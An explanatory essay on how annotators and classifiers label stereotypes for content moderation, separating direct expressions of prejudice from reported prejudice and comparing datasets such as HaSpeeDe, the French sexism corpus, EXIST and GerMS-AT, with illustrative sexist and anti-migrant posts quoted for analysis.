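# Direct, reported and benevolent prejudice: labelling stereotypes for content moderation

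## Prejudice, stereotypes and how posts are labelled

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, hides or removes. Large platforms carry far more posts than people could read, so they use classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as "hateful" and "acceptable". Developers train and test these programs on posts that human annotators have already labelled. If the annotators give two kinds of post the same label, a classifier trained on those labels will probably do the same.

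Posts about social groups make this hard. A writer may state a prejudice, may report a prejudice that came from someone else, or may mean well and restate a stereotype anyway, and the wording can be nearly identical each time. Six invented posts show how close they come:

- (A) "Women can't do engineering."
- (B) "My manager told me women can't do engineering."
- (C) "Women bring a gentleness to engineering that men lack."
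- (D) "Girls are just as good at maths as boys."
- (E) "My manager says women are too kind for engineering."
- (F) "'Women can't do engineering.' Just quoting, but he has a point."

All six concern women or girls, because much of the research on labelling deals with sexism. The terms apply to any group, and some of the clearest labelled examples concern migrants and Roma.

### Stereotype, prejudice and hate speech

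A stereotype is a belief that members of a social group share a trait, which can be unfavourable or favourable. The survey *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) gives the examples "Women are naturally bad at driving" and "Asian people are good at math".

Prejudice is an attitude towards people based on their group membership. Psychologists usually use "stereotype" for thoughts about a group, "prejudice" for feelings and "discrimination" for behaviour. Some definitions of prejudice are narrower, such as Gordon Allport's from 1954, which begins with "an antipathy based on faulty and inflexible generalization" (reproduced in a book extract on Perlego). Allport's wording excludes warm but condescending attitudes, which the wider definition can include.

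Hate speech has no agreed definition, but most definitions cover speech that attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a race, religion or gender.

Chierchiello, Bourgeade and colleagues (2024) note in *Studying Reactions to Stereotypes in Teenagers* that people often use "stereotype" and "prejudice" almost as synonyms, because stereotypes form the cognitive core of prejudice, which in turn surfaces as discrimination or hate speech. Stereotypes, prejudice and hate speech tend to appear together, but each can occur alone. Someone who believes that Dutch people are tall but has no feelings about them either way holds a stereotype without prejudice. Prejudice can also occur without a stereotype, since people sometimes react badly to a group without knowing even a superficial reason to dislike it, as the psychologist Susan Fiske writes in her textbook module *Prejudice,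 Discrimination, and Stereotyping*. An employer who distrusts migrants but never writes about them is prejudiced without producing hate speech. Hate speech can also come from a writer who doesn't share the attitude it expresses. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) point out in *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, that some speakers use hate strategically, for political ends.

Labelled data show the same independence between stereotypes and hate speech. Sanguinetti, Comandini and colleagues (2020), in *HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020*, report on a competition for software that detects hate speech in Italian. The material was some 8,000 tweets and 500 news headlines, and the groups in question were immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Annotators recorded separately whether each text was hateful and whether it contained a stereotype. Sanguinetti and colleagues print one example of each combination:

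| Text (translated) | Hate speech | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| A demand to clear away all Roma camps and clean "the filth they leave behind" | Yes | Yes |
| "They must be sunk", about a ship carrying migrants | Yes | No |
| "Istat confirms: migrants come to Italy to sponge off (us)" | No | Yes |
| A headline reporting that customs police seized a ship and migrants got off | No | No |

The second text expresses hatred but attributes no trait to migrants as a group. The third attributes a trait to all migrants in the tone of a news item, and the annotators did not label it hateful. Istat, which it mentions, is the Italian statistics office.

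### How definitions of hate speech differ

People who use a dataset with a "hate speech" label need to know what its makers meant by the term, but sometimes they cannot find out. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 23 (17%) have no definition, 71 (53%) adopt an earlier one and 41 (30%) have their own. Among the definitions, 60% specify the basis of the hate, such as race or religion, and 36% refer to intent. A definition that doesn't mention intent gives annotators no guidance on whether good intentions count when they label a well-meant post.

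The wording can settle a case one way or the other. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and chatbots. Post A, "Women can't do engineering", gets different answers from them:

- Mandl and colleagues (2021) include "ascribing negative attributes or deficiencies to groups of individuals". Post A does that.
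- The code of conduct between the European Commission and internet companies covers public incitement to violence or hatred, and its list of grounds runs from race and colour to religion and ethnicity. Post A incites nobody, and gender is missing from the list.
- Davidson and colleagues (2017) ask whether the language expresses hatred or aims to insult. Four words from a stranger rarely reveal that.

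None of the 20 definitions mentions a writer who repeats a prejudice to report it. The United Nations' definition covers any communication that "uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are. The annotator has to decide whether post B "uses" such language or only reports the manager's.

Some of this variety reflects different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* draws on the legal scholar Robert Post, who observed that hate speech can be defined by the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it contains or its connection to human dignity. A definition based on words is the easiest to automate, but it misses "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur, and flags slurs that members of the target group have reclaimed. Post advises choosing a definition for the results one wants from it. A label made for one purpose,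 such as studying how opinions vary, may therefore work badly for another, such as deciding which posts to remove.

### From label to decision

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) divides the making of a dataset into seven steps, from defining hate to combining the annotators' answers. A platform then trains a classifier, sets a threshold and decides what action to take on a post.

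The annotation scheme is the set of labels, with instructions, that annotators apply to each post. Its structure can determine how a post is labelled before anyone considers the details. Wang and colleagues found 34 datasets with a plain yes-or-no label and 54 with labels in a hierarchy. In 43 of the hierarchies, the first question is also yes-or-no, typically whether the post is hateful, and questions about the target or severity follow only after a "yes". An annotator who finds post C inoffensive therefore answers "no" and stops, so C gets the same label as a post that has nothing to do with prejudice. Seven datasets avoid this by having annotators answer several independent questions about every post.

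Following Röttger and colleagues (2022), Bhandari distinguishes two kinds of annotation guidelines by how much of their own judgement annotators use. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one view of what counts as hateful, with reference examples for hard cases, whatever they think themselves. Under descriptive guidelines, they give their own opinions in answer to a question such as "do you consider this text hateful?", and the spread of answers is treated as information. Bhandari recommends prescriptive guidelines for a moderation system. That seems right for posts B and F, because without a rule on quotation, each annotator will invent one. But prescriptive rules go out of date. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and X have changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, so labels that matched a platform's rules when they were applied may no longer match.

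More than half of the datasets in the survey (78 of 135) come with no information about their annotators. Yet annotators' backgrounds affect how they label posts. Bhandari cites Sap and colleagues (2022), who found that Black annotators were more likely than white annotators to rate anti-Black posts as offensive. To measure how far annotators agree with each other, researchers use statistics such as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

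When annotators disagree, the dataset's makers usually reduce their answers to one label. The most common method is a simple majority, which Wang and colleagues found in 48 datasets. For another 27, the makers brought in extra annotators; for eight, they held meetings to resolve disputes; and for nine, they discarded the disputed posts. Discarding them removes the hardest cases from the dataset, probably including posts like C and F. Makers can instead use a soft label, which keeps the share of annotators who chose each category. If three annotators out of ten call a post toxic, a majority vote labels it acceptable and doesn't record the three objections. According to Bhandari, Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, was trained with a score of 0.3 for such a post.

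Developers can train a classifier on thousands of labelled posts, or they can prompt a general language model with a definition and use the labelled posts only to check its verdicts. With the second method, the wording of the definition directly affects the model's errors. Melis and colleagues tested three small open models, all much weaker than current ones, on three datasets. Adding a definition to the prompt made Llama-3 miss fewer hateful posts but wrongly flag more acceptable ones, while it made Mistral flag fewer acceptable posts. The same definition can therefore make one model stricter and another more lenient, so a moderation team cannot assume that a clearer definition will improve the results.

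Many classifiers give each post a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the platform sets a threshold above which it acts. It might remove posts that score over 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human moderator. The system can flag an acceptable post as hateful (a false positive) or miss a hateful one (a false negative). Lowering the threshold catches more hateful posts but also flags more acceptable ones. Melis and colleagues describe the choice as one between high recall (catching as many of the hateful posts as possible) and high precision (making sure that most flagged posts are hateful).

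The share of a classifier's flags that are mistakes also depends on how common hate speech is. If 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 hateful posts and 198 acceptable ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are mistakes. Test collections can hide this because their makers include a much larger share of hateful posts than platforms usually see. About 42% of the Italian tweets were hateful, as are 68% of the posts in HateCheck, a set of short posts written to test classifiers. A classifier's precision will therefore look far better on such a collection than in daily use on a platform.

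Both kinds of error also depend on what the guidelines define as the correct label. If they count every mention of a stereotype as a violation, removing post B is not an error by the dataset's standard and does not add to the false positive rate, however unfair it looks to the woman who wrote it.

### One label for six posts

Suppose a platform uses a single label, "contains a stereotype". A reasonable definition to try is the one in Sanguinetti and colleagues, "any explicit or implicit reference to typical beliefs and attitudes about a given target". All six posts fit it, even D, which compares girls and boys in order to deny a difference. A platform that acts on the label alone therefore treats the employee who complains about her manager in B the same as the person who writes A in earnest.

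A single label "hostile" has the opposite weakness. Post C is a compliment, D is a defence of girls, and E passes on a remark whose key word is "kind". Annotators looking for hostility may let all three through, and classifiers trained on their labels will tend to miss such posts too. In the Italian competition, Sanguinetti and colleagues suspected that most teams in the stereotype task had simply adapted their hate speech detectors. Among tweets that contained a stereotype, the three best entries all missed 21% of those without hate speech, against 5% of those with it. In headlines the gap was smaller, at 35% against 28%. This pattern fits the suspicion that the entries were partly detecting hostility. But these were systems from 2020, and the stereotypes concerned migrants and minorities rather than women, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would miss post C.

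Applying both labels, as the Italian annotators did, would help with C, which could then be labelled as a stereotype but not as hate. It would not help with B, because neither label records that the claim came from the manager or whether the writer agrees with it.

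## Direct expressions of prejudice

A direct expression of prejudice is a post whose writer puts prejudiced content forward as true or as a call to act. Posts A and B both contain the words "women can't do engineering", but only the writer of A presents them as true. The label depends on whether the writer is committed to the content, in the sense used in the philosophy of language. The writer need not be rude or be talking to the people concerned.

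### Speech acts and commitment

Philosophers distinguish the content of a sentence from what a person does by uttering it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the content that the door is shut. A speaker uses the first to ask whether this is so, the second to demand it and the third to claim it. Asking, demanding and claiming are speech acts that differ in force.

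The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out how J. L. Austin, the founder of speech act theory, distinguished several things that people do when they speak. The writer of post A produces four words with a certain meaning (the locutionary act) and by doing so claims that women can't do engineering (the illocutionary act). By making that claim, the writer may also insult a reader or put her off applying for a course (the perlocutionary act). Definitions of hate speech based on harm depend on such effects, which vary from reader to reader. The definition used here is based on the illocutionary act, which annotators have a better chance of recognising from the post.

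Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, divides commitment to a claim into two parts. The first is accountability, which means that others may criticise the speaker if the claim is false. The second is a duty to defend the claim or take it back when someone asks "Is that true?" or "How do you know?" Either part can occur alone. A man who says over dinner that he guesses two absent colleagues are having an affair doesn't have to answer "How do you know?", but he still deserves blame if he knew of an innocent explanation. A student in a debating contest has to defend her side's claims, but nobody can fairly blame her if they are false. In Marsili's definition, an assertion requires both parts, and the speaker must also express the claim explicitly and present it as true.

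Annotators can use the question "How do you know?" as a test. It is fair to ask the writer of A this, but the writer of B could reply that she never said women can't do engineering. She would still have to answer "Did he really say that?", because she is committed to her report about the manager.

The test doesn't work for commands, since nobody can sensibly answer "Keep women out of engineering!" with "Is that true?". Commands are meant to change the world rather than describe it, so the definition also includes calls to act. Without them, it would leave out "They must be sunk", the Italian tweet about a ship carrying migrants. Its writer wants people dead but doesn't describe anything.

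Annotators cannot see what a writer believes, but they don't need to. An insincere promise is still a promise, and a politician who posts A to win votes has still asserted it, whatever he thinks of women engineers. Morency, Oswald and de Saussure, in *Explicitness, implicitness and commitment attribution*, focus on the commitment that hearers attribute to a speaker rather than the speaker's actual commitment. This describes an annotator's job well, and it means that annotators may disagree about the same post.

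### Speaking to women and speaking about them

Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020), in *He said "who's gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?"*, divide direct expressions further. (ACL is a conference on computational linguistics.) They labelled about 12,000 French tweets and found sexist content in 4,047, most of which were reports of sexism. The other 825 fall into two groups:

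- **"Direct"** tweets speak to their target, often as "you" or in a command. One reads, in translation, "You're a woman I'll never agree with you about football".
- **"Descriptive"** tweets make a claim about a woman or women in the third person. One reasons that "women love cleaning the house", so Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of Paris, should clean the city's streets herself.

A tweet telling women from Dijon not to talk about football is "direct" in this scheme because it addresses the women it disparages, regardless of how many there are.

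Chiril and colleagues rank "direct" tweets as having the greater impact on the victim. They argue that the writer of a second-person claim demands a reaction from the woman addressed and presses her to accept the claim about her, which makes it an insult. The writer of a third-person claim makes no such demand, so the claim "may have a lower impact".

This argument is reasonable, but they did not test it. Their annotators sorted tweets by form, and nobody measured how women responded to either group. A comparison would have been difficult anyway, with only 45 "direct" tweets against 780 "descriptive" ones, and the researchers merged the two groups when they trained classifiers. They also accept that a woman who reads a descriptive tweet can feel targeted by it, so a tweet about all women has many potential targets.

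Research on wording gives the ranking only partial support. *Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) compared hate speech aimed at a specific person or entity with hate speech about a whole group. Hate speech aimed at a specific target was angrier and contained more name-calling, but words such as "murder", "exterminate" and "kill" were typical of hate speech about groups. The study examined language rather than its effects, so it doesn't settle which kind does more harm. It does suggest that a platform would be unwise to treat third-person posts as milder by default.

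The writer's commitment also doesn't depend on whether a post addresses its target. Chiril and colleagues focus on what the addressee of a tweet is meant to accept, while Marsili focuses on what the speaker is answerable for. The man who refuses to discuss football with a woman and the man who wants the mayor to sweep the streets are equally answerable for their views of women, so both tweets are direct expressions of prejudice in the sense used here. A platform concerned with harassment can separately record whether a post addresses its target.

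### Four meanings of "direct"

Chiril and colleagues use "direct" for posts that address their target. Other researchers use the same word for different properties. In *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019), a study of English, French and Arabic tweets, a tweet is "direct" if it names its target explicitly and "indirect" if the target is harder to make out. In Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, "directness" separates explicit abuse from implied abuse. Two short posts are enough to show the conflict:

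| Meaning of "direct" | Post A: "Women can't do engineering" | "Back to the kitchen, love", sent to a woman engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the target | No | Yes |
| Names the target group | Yes | No |
| Is explicit, not implied | Yes | No |
| Is the writer's own statement, not a report | Yes | Yes |

The last row gives the meaning of "direct" in "direct expression of prejudice". This use has a precedent in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), which lists a collection of English and Spanish tweets with the labels "direct", "reported" and "judgmental". The similar word "directed" adds to the confusion. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) uses it for abuse of a specific person or entity, as opposed to a group. The paper treats explicitness separately, so abuse of either sort can be explicit or implicit.

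The confusion causes problems when developers combine datasets to get more training data. Suppose someone merges the two French collections because both have a label called "direct". "Women love cleaning the house" names its target but doesn't address anyone, so it is direct under one collection's rules but not the other's. A classifier trained on the merged data would receive opposite labels for the same kind of sentence. It would also learn mostly one meaning of "direct", because *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* contributes 2,198 direct French tweets and Chiril and colleagues only 45.

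Other labels have similar problems. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues compared the labels of 18 English datasets and found that some researchers use "target" for the target of abuse, while others use "topic", "theme" or "domain". They propose translating every dataset's labels into one shared taxonomy. That would help, as long as the translators read the original guidelines and don't just match label names.

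### Disclaimers

Some writers introduce a prejudiced claim by anticipating the objection. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, collected 3,826 tweets from 2008 to 2019 that contained the title phrase. They based their annotation guidelines on statements psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes, and had five crowdworkers judge each tweet in a sample. They counted a tweet as sexist if at least three crowdworkers found its content or its phrasing sexist.

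In a pilot study, annotators were more likely to assume a statement was sexist when it followed the phrase "call me sexist, but". The researchers therefore removed the phrase and showed annotators only the rest of each tweet. Annotators judged 773 of the 1,280 tweets in the sample (60%) to be sexist. They also judged two older collections that earlier researchers had labelled sexist, and found only 41% of one and 27% of the other to be sexist.

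The phrase is a good way to find sexist tweets but a poor basis for labelling them, since two in five didn't count as sexist once it was removed. Bad language is an equally poor guide, because most tweets in every collection were civil, and whether they were sexist depended on what the writer claimed. Small changes to the claim could change the label. When Samory and colleagues asked crowdworkers to remove the sexism from tweets with as few edits as possible, for instance by changing "not as smart as men" to "as smart as men", annotators found sexism in only 2.3% of the results.

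A disclaimer of this kind does not reduce the writer's commitment to the claim. Someone who writes "call me sexist, but women can't drive" expects criticism and makes the claim anyway. One tweet in the study ends "call me sexist or whatever but it is true". A writer who uses "I'm not sexist, but" also keeps the claim while rejecting the accusation. To withdraw commitment, a writer would have to reject the claim itself, as in "people say women can't drive, which is rubbish".

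Annotators should therefore judge the rest of the post as if the disclaimer were absent. Hiding the phrase is safer, because Samory and colleagues hid it and did not test whether people can ignore it when told to.

### Questions, jokes and irony

A rhetorical question has the force of an assertion. "Since when can women do engineering?" implies that they cannot, and its writer is as committed to the stereotype as the writer of A. A pupil who asks "Are women worse at engineering?" because she wants to know is not making a claim, although a reader may still find the question hurtful. To tell the two apart, annotators can ask whether a factual answer would satisfy the writer. They will sometimes have to guess when they see a post without the surrounding conversation.

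Jokes are harder to label. One tweet that Samory and colleagues used to illustrate their annotation form reads "when I play Sims 3, I put my wifes bed in the kitchen". The writer is hardly committed to the literal claim about a computer game, since nobody would seriously ask whether it is true. But the joke only works if readers recognise the idea that a wife belongs in the kitchen, and nothing in the tweet mocks that idea. The form includes the option "not a direct statement of sexist opinion", which counts as not sexist. An annotator could reasonably choose either this option or one of the sexist categories.

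A workable rule is to label a joke as a direct expression of prejudice if it mocks the group and as something else if it mocks the prejudice. This is a policy choice, and a platform could also decide that joking lowers the speaker's commitment to the stereotype enough to justify a milder response. None of the studies described here measured how committed readers think a joker is to the stereotype behind the joke.

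In an ironic post, the writer means the opposite of the literal words. "Sure, women can't do engineering, which is why my bridge is still standing" repeats all of post A, but its writer rejects the claim. Irony can also express prejudice, as in "Brilliant, another woman driver", which uses words of praise to express contempt. Annotators should label what the writer means. They often won't be able to tell from the text, which is why Samory and colleagues list sarcasm, joking and quoting among the limits of their method. Chiril and colleagues gave their annotators a "no decision" option for tweets that lacked context or whose sexism was only in a picture, video or link, and then removed those 1,053 tweets from the corpus. The option is also useful to a moderation team because it shows which posts need someone to read the conversation.

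### Prejudice that the writer takes for granted

A writer can also convey a prejudice without stating it. "Her female lack of logic held her back" and "Her female lack of logic didn't hold her back" make opposite claims, but the writer of either sentence assumes that women lack logic. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and the usual test is whether it remains when the sentence is negated. Questions can carry presuppositions too. A tweet in the French corpus quotes a boss who asked an employee "who's going to cook for your husband when you're away?". The boss assumed, without saying so, that the cooking was her job.

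Marsili's definition of assertion excludes presuppositions, because the speaker doesn't express them explicitly. People still seem to hold speakers to what they presuppose. In *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018), participants read stories in which two colleagues gave them the same false information. In one story, about a missing projector, a colleague might say outright that Louis had removed it, presuppose that someone had removed it ("It was Louis who removed the projector"), or only hint at the removal by mentioning that Louis had given a presentation at another office. Participants then learned that nobody had removed the projector, and chose which of the two colleagues they would trust on an unrelated matter.

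Speakers who presupposed the falsehood lost as much trust as those who stated it. In the larger of the comparisons, the 151 participants split evenly between the two. Speakers who hinted lost less trust: 73% of participants preferred the colleague who had hinted to the one who had stated the falsehood, and 77% preferred the hinter to the one who had presupposed it. The stories did not involve prejudice, and people may judge a false remark about a projector differently from a slight against women. Still, the results favour defining direct expressions by commitment rather than assertion, since a definition that required an explicit claim would miss the remark about "female lack of logic".

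Hints are harder to classify. Another tweet in the French corpus says of a woman on television, "I'm not asking what she did under the desk" to get there. The writer could deny having suggested anything, but few people would believe him. In the experiments on promises in *Commitment and communication*, participants held speakers to what they meant and not only to what they said, particularly when the meaning mattered to the hearer. That finding does not fit easily with the projector story, in which hinting had milder consequences for the speaker. It is sensible to label a hint as a direct expression only where the context leaves no other plausible reading, as in the tweet about the desk.

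### Posts A and F

Post A is the simplest case. Its writer makes an explicit claim, nothing in the post attributes the claim to anyone else, and "How do you know?" is a fair reply. Chiril and colleagues would call it descriptive, since it is about women rather than addressed to them. Context could change the label. If A were a reply to "What's the silliest thing your boss ever told you?", it would be a report.

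Post F reads "'Women can't do engineering.' Just quoting, but he has a point." With the quotation marks and "just quoting", the writer attributes the sentence to someone else. If the post ended there, the writer would be committed only to a man having said it. By adding "he has a point", the writer also endorses the claim. The endorsement is vague, and if challenged, the writer might say only that there is something in the claim, but would still have to explain what. F is therefore a direct expression of prejudice that also contains a report. Similarly, the writer of the Italian tweet that begins "Istat confirms" attributes the claim about migrants to the statistics office and, by choosing "confirms", presents it as established fact.

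## Reports of other people's prejudice

A post is reported prejudice if it attributes prejudiced words or conduct to a source other than the writer and the writer doesn't endorse them. Post B, "My manager told me women can't do engineering", meets both conditions. Post F meets only the first, because its writer adds "he has a point".

A post can report a prejudice without naming anyone who holds it, as in "Plenty of people still think women can't do engineering". A writer can also describe a view she has given up, as in "At school I thought girls couldn't do engineering". The prejudice was her own, but she no longer holds it, so it makes sense to treat the post as a report.

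Some reports of prejudice describe conduct and contain no prejudiced words. In one French tweet, which Chiril and colleagues class as reported sexism, a woman wakes up on the metro to find the hand of the man next to her on her leg. Reports of conduct are fairly easy to tell from direct expressions of prejudice, but reports of what someone said are harder because they can contain the same sentence as a direct expression.

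### Why people repeat prejudiced remarks

In testimony, the target of the prejudice describes what happened. *An Annotated Corpus for Sexism Detection in French Tweets* (Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues, 2020), a second paper on the same tweets, includes a tweet about a man who told the writer it was "normal that they are paid less because pregnant=less working time". Such tweets often contain a reporting verb ("he told me"), a quotation or a hashtag. Many also mention a place, because the incidents often happened in public.

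News and research posts relay what happened to other people. *CoRoSeOf* (Höfels, Çöltekin and Mădroane, 2022), a study of Romanian tweets, gives the example of a writer who has just heard about another murdered woman, the twentieth that year, and blames the justice system. Researchers similarly report other people's prejudice when they publish examples of hate speech.

People also quote prejudice to condemn it. A reply that begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" repeats an antisemitic claim to reject it. This is called counterspeech, which is speech that answers or opposes hateful speech.

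Finally, a writer can report a remark without commenting on it, as in "A man on the radio this morning said women make poor engineers." The writer may be angry, amused or quietly in agreement. Readers who know her will probably guess correctly, but an annotator who sees only the sentence cannot tell.

The first three kinds overlap. Most people who describe harassment also object to it, and a journalist can report a politician's remark and criticise it in the same sentence. Annotators seldom need to choose between these kinds, because all three contain some sign of the writer's purpose. Neutral relaying contains none, so annotators can judge it only by the absence of an endorsement.

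### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about the fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself.

Gligorić and colleagues look at two kinds of mention in online posts. The writer either attributes words to somebody, as in "Dan said 'bananas'", or comments on a word or phrase, for instance by objecting to it. A stricter definition would cover only exact quotation and leave out post B, whose writer paraphrases her manager. He may have said "Engineering isn't really for girls". The broader definition suits moderation better, because a woman describing what her boss said shouldn't have to remember his exact words.

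In edited prose, quotation marks or italics usually show that the writer is mentioning words, but informal posts often omit them. Gligorić and colleagues print five replies to hateful or false statements, and only one has quotation marks around the words it responds to. Another reads "What do you mean by being forced fed?", in answer to a complaint that schools force Islam on children. Writers probably omit the marks because they type quickly, many platforms don't offer italics, and the conversation normally shows whose words a reply refers to. An annotator who sees only the reply doesn't have that context.

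A reply can share much of its wording with the statement it opposes. Gligorić and colleagues compared 1,826 hateful or misleading statements with replies that opposed them and found that the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. A run only slightly longer than that can express an entire stereotype, such as "Women can't do engineering."

A writer can mention a claim and still be committed to it, as post F shows. Gligorić and colleagues likewise treat the distinction between use and mention as related to commitment but separate from it. Annotators should therefore treat signs of mention as evidence about what the writer is committed to, and choose the label based on that commitment.

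The reporting verb often helps show whether the writer agrees with the reported claim. "My manager pointed out that women can't do engineering" attributes the claim to the manager, but "pointed out" implies that the claim is true, so the writer accepts it too. "Admitted" and "realised" work the same way. "Claims" suggests that the writer doubts it, while "says" and "told me" don't show whether the writer agrees.

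### Two corpora with very different counts

Chiril and colleagues use the label "reporting" for both accounts of sexist experiences and denunciations of sexist behaviour. They group it with "direct" and "descriptive" under the heading "sexist content", but regard only the other two as really sexist. The guidelines state that "reporting tweets must not be considered as sexist in a context of moderation". A tweet can therefore be labelled "sexist content" without counting as sexist, which is coherent provided that anyone using the data reads both levels of the label.

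Höfels and colleagues borrowed the three categories for their Romanian corpus and defined "sexist reporting" as a tweet about an act of sexism that the writer witnessed or heard about from others. The two teams ended up with very different proportions:

| Label | French tweets | Romanian tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 45 | 2,171 |
| Descriptive | 780 | 1,507 |
| Reporting | 3,222 | 219 |
| Non-sexist | 7,787 | 35,348 |
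| Total | 11,834 | 39,245 |
| Reporting as a share of sexist content | 80% | 6% |

The way the French tweets were collected probably raised the share of reports, so the data don't show that French users mostly report sexism while Romanian users mostly commit it. The French team collected tweets from October 2017 to May 2018, at the height of the #MeToo movement. Besides keywords and the names of politicians, they searched for hashtags that women were using to share their experiences, such as #balancetonporc ("squeal on your pig"). One of their two papers reports about 205,000 tweets, 70,000 of them with such hashtags, and the other reports about 115,000, with 30,000. By either count, about a quarter to a third of the tweets had a hashtag associated with testimony or with protest against sexism.

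Chiril and colleagues note that the hashtags were about equally common in tweets with and without sexist content, which they see as a considerable reduction in bias. This balance does mean that a hashtag alone doesn't reveal a tweet's label. For example, "Laetitia Casta disagrees with #balancetonporc", about a French actress, counts as non-sexist because it describes no sexist incident. But the balance doesn't make the proportion of reports representative of French Twitter.

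By contrast, the Romanian team's filters probably removed many reports before any annotator saw them. The team collected tweets in the early summer of 2021, finding three quarters of them by searching for words likely to occur in sexist or offensive tweets and the rest by searching for the most frequent words in Romanian. They removed quote tweets, in which a user comments on someone else's tweet, along with tweets that contained links and all tweets from verified accounts. They had sensible reasons, since links often belong to advertisements. But people who condemn a remark often do so in a quote tweet, and people who share news usually link to it.

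Höfels and colleagues call reports "surprisingly rare" in their data and suggest that the difference from the French corpus may come from the users or from the sampling and keywords. Sampling seems the better explanation, although only French and Romanian samples collected in the same way could confirm it. The list of sexist keywords cannot be the main cause, because even among the Romanian tweets found through ordinary words, only 26 of the 565 with sexist content were reports. The filters could still be, since they applied both to these tweets and to those found through sexist keywords.

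If a developer ignores the second level of the French labels and trains a system to remove everything labelled "sexist content", four out of five of its examples of posts to remove will be reports of sexism. The dataset's creators wanted platforms to leave these reports alone.

### Whether a report counts as sexist

EXIST, an annual competition for software that detects sexism in English and Spanish, has a similar hierarchy but a different rule at the top. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, explain that a tweet counts as sexist at the first level if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. At the second level, systems sort the sexist tweets by the writer's intention:

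- "Direct" tweets are sexist in themselves or incite sexism.
- "Reported" tweets share a sexist situation that a woman or women suffered, whether the writer tells it in the first person or the third.
- "Judgemental" tweets condemn sexist situations or behaviour. The example is "As usual, the woman was the one quitting her job for the family's welfare..."

Plaza and colleagues illustrate "reported" with the tweet about the hand on the metro. This tweet gets nearly the same second-level label in the French and EXIST schemes, but Chiril and colleagues consider it not really sexist, while in EXIST the correct answer to "sexist or not?" is yes.

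EXIST's rule is reasonable for finding every tweet that deals with sexism, including those that object to it, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to remove. In their scoring, the organisers treat confusing "not sexist" with any sexist category as a more serious error than confusing two sexist categories. A system that labels the metro tweet "direct" is therefore penalised less than one that labels it "not sexist". Yet on a platform that removes direct sexism, the "direct" label would take down a woman's account of harassment, while the "not sexist" label would leave it up.

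The boundary between "reported" and "judgemental" is also awkward, because the two labels exclude each other and many posts both report sexism and condemn it. In one tweet that Chiril and colleagues put in their single "reporting" category, the writer asks why a commentator had to discuss Theresa May's shoes and call her a tease. In EXIST, that tweet would fit "judgemental" at least as well as "reported". For memes and TikTok videos, the organisers offer only "direct" and "judgemental". If a woman in a video calmly describes what her manager told her, an annotator has to label the video as a condemnation, as sexist in itself or as not sexist.

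EXIST has no obvious category for neutrally relaying someone else's prejudice either. For example, "A man on the radio said women make poor engineers" neither describes something a particular woman suffered nor condemns anything.

*Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (Petrak and Krenn, 2022) describes a collection of reader comments from an Austrian newspaper. The collection is the basis of GerMS-AT, a dataset whose creators recognised that reports of other people's prejudice need a labelling rule. Women made up only a third of the people commenting, and many stayed away because of sexist comments. Experienced forum moderators helped write the guidelines and did most of the labelling, scoring each comment from 0 (no misogyny) to 4 (extreme).

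Petrak and Krenn list "reported sexism" among the difficulties that the guidelines were meant to clear up, and credit the term to Chiril and colleagues. *GERMS-AT Annotation Guidelines*, the English version by Krenn, Petrak and colleagues, repeats this aim, but none of the nine criteria that follow covers reports. Annotators have to work out from the general instructions how to label post B.

Those instructions give little help. Annotators judge each comment without seeing the rest of the discussion, and they should neither explain away an obviously sexist context nor imagine one that isn't there. The guidelines list the two-word comment "Frauen halt" ("Just women") as sexist. If a reader had written it to mock an earlier commenter, it would be a report of his attitude, but an annotator who sees only those two words can't know that. The scale also complicates labelling because annotators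 grade sexist comments by how uncomfortable they feel when reading them, and a good account of harassment is uncomfortable to read. The consequences of mislabelling are milder than they would be with automatic removal, since the newspaper's classifier alerts human moderators, who can look at the discussion.

OpenAI has published a clearer rule. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the categories behind the company's moderation classifier at the time. Undesired content includes hateful content that threatens or calls for violence (H2) and "derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements" (H1). Neutral statements that refer to a group (H0.a) are acceptable, as is "contextualized hate speech" (H0.b), for which the paper gives the example of "a quote of other individual's statement in order to provide commentary".

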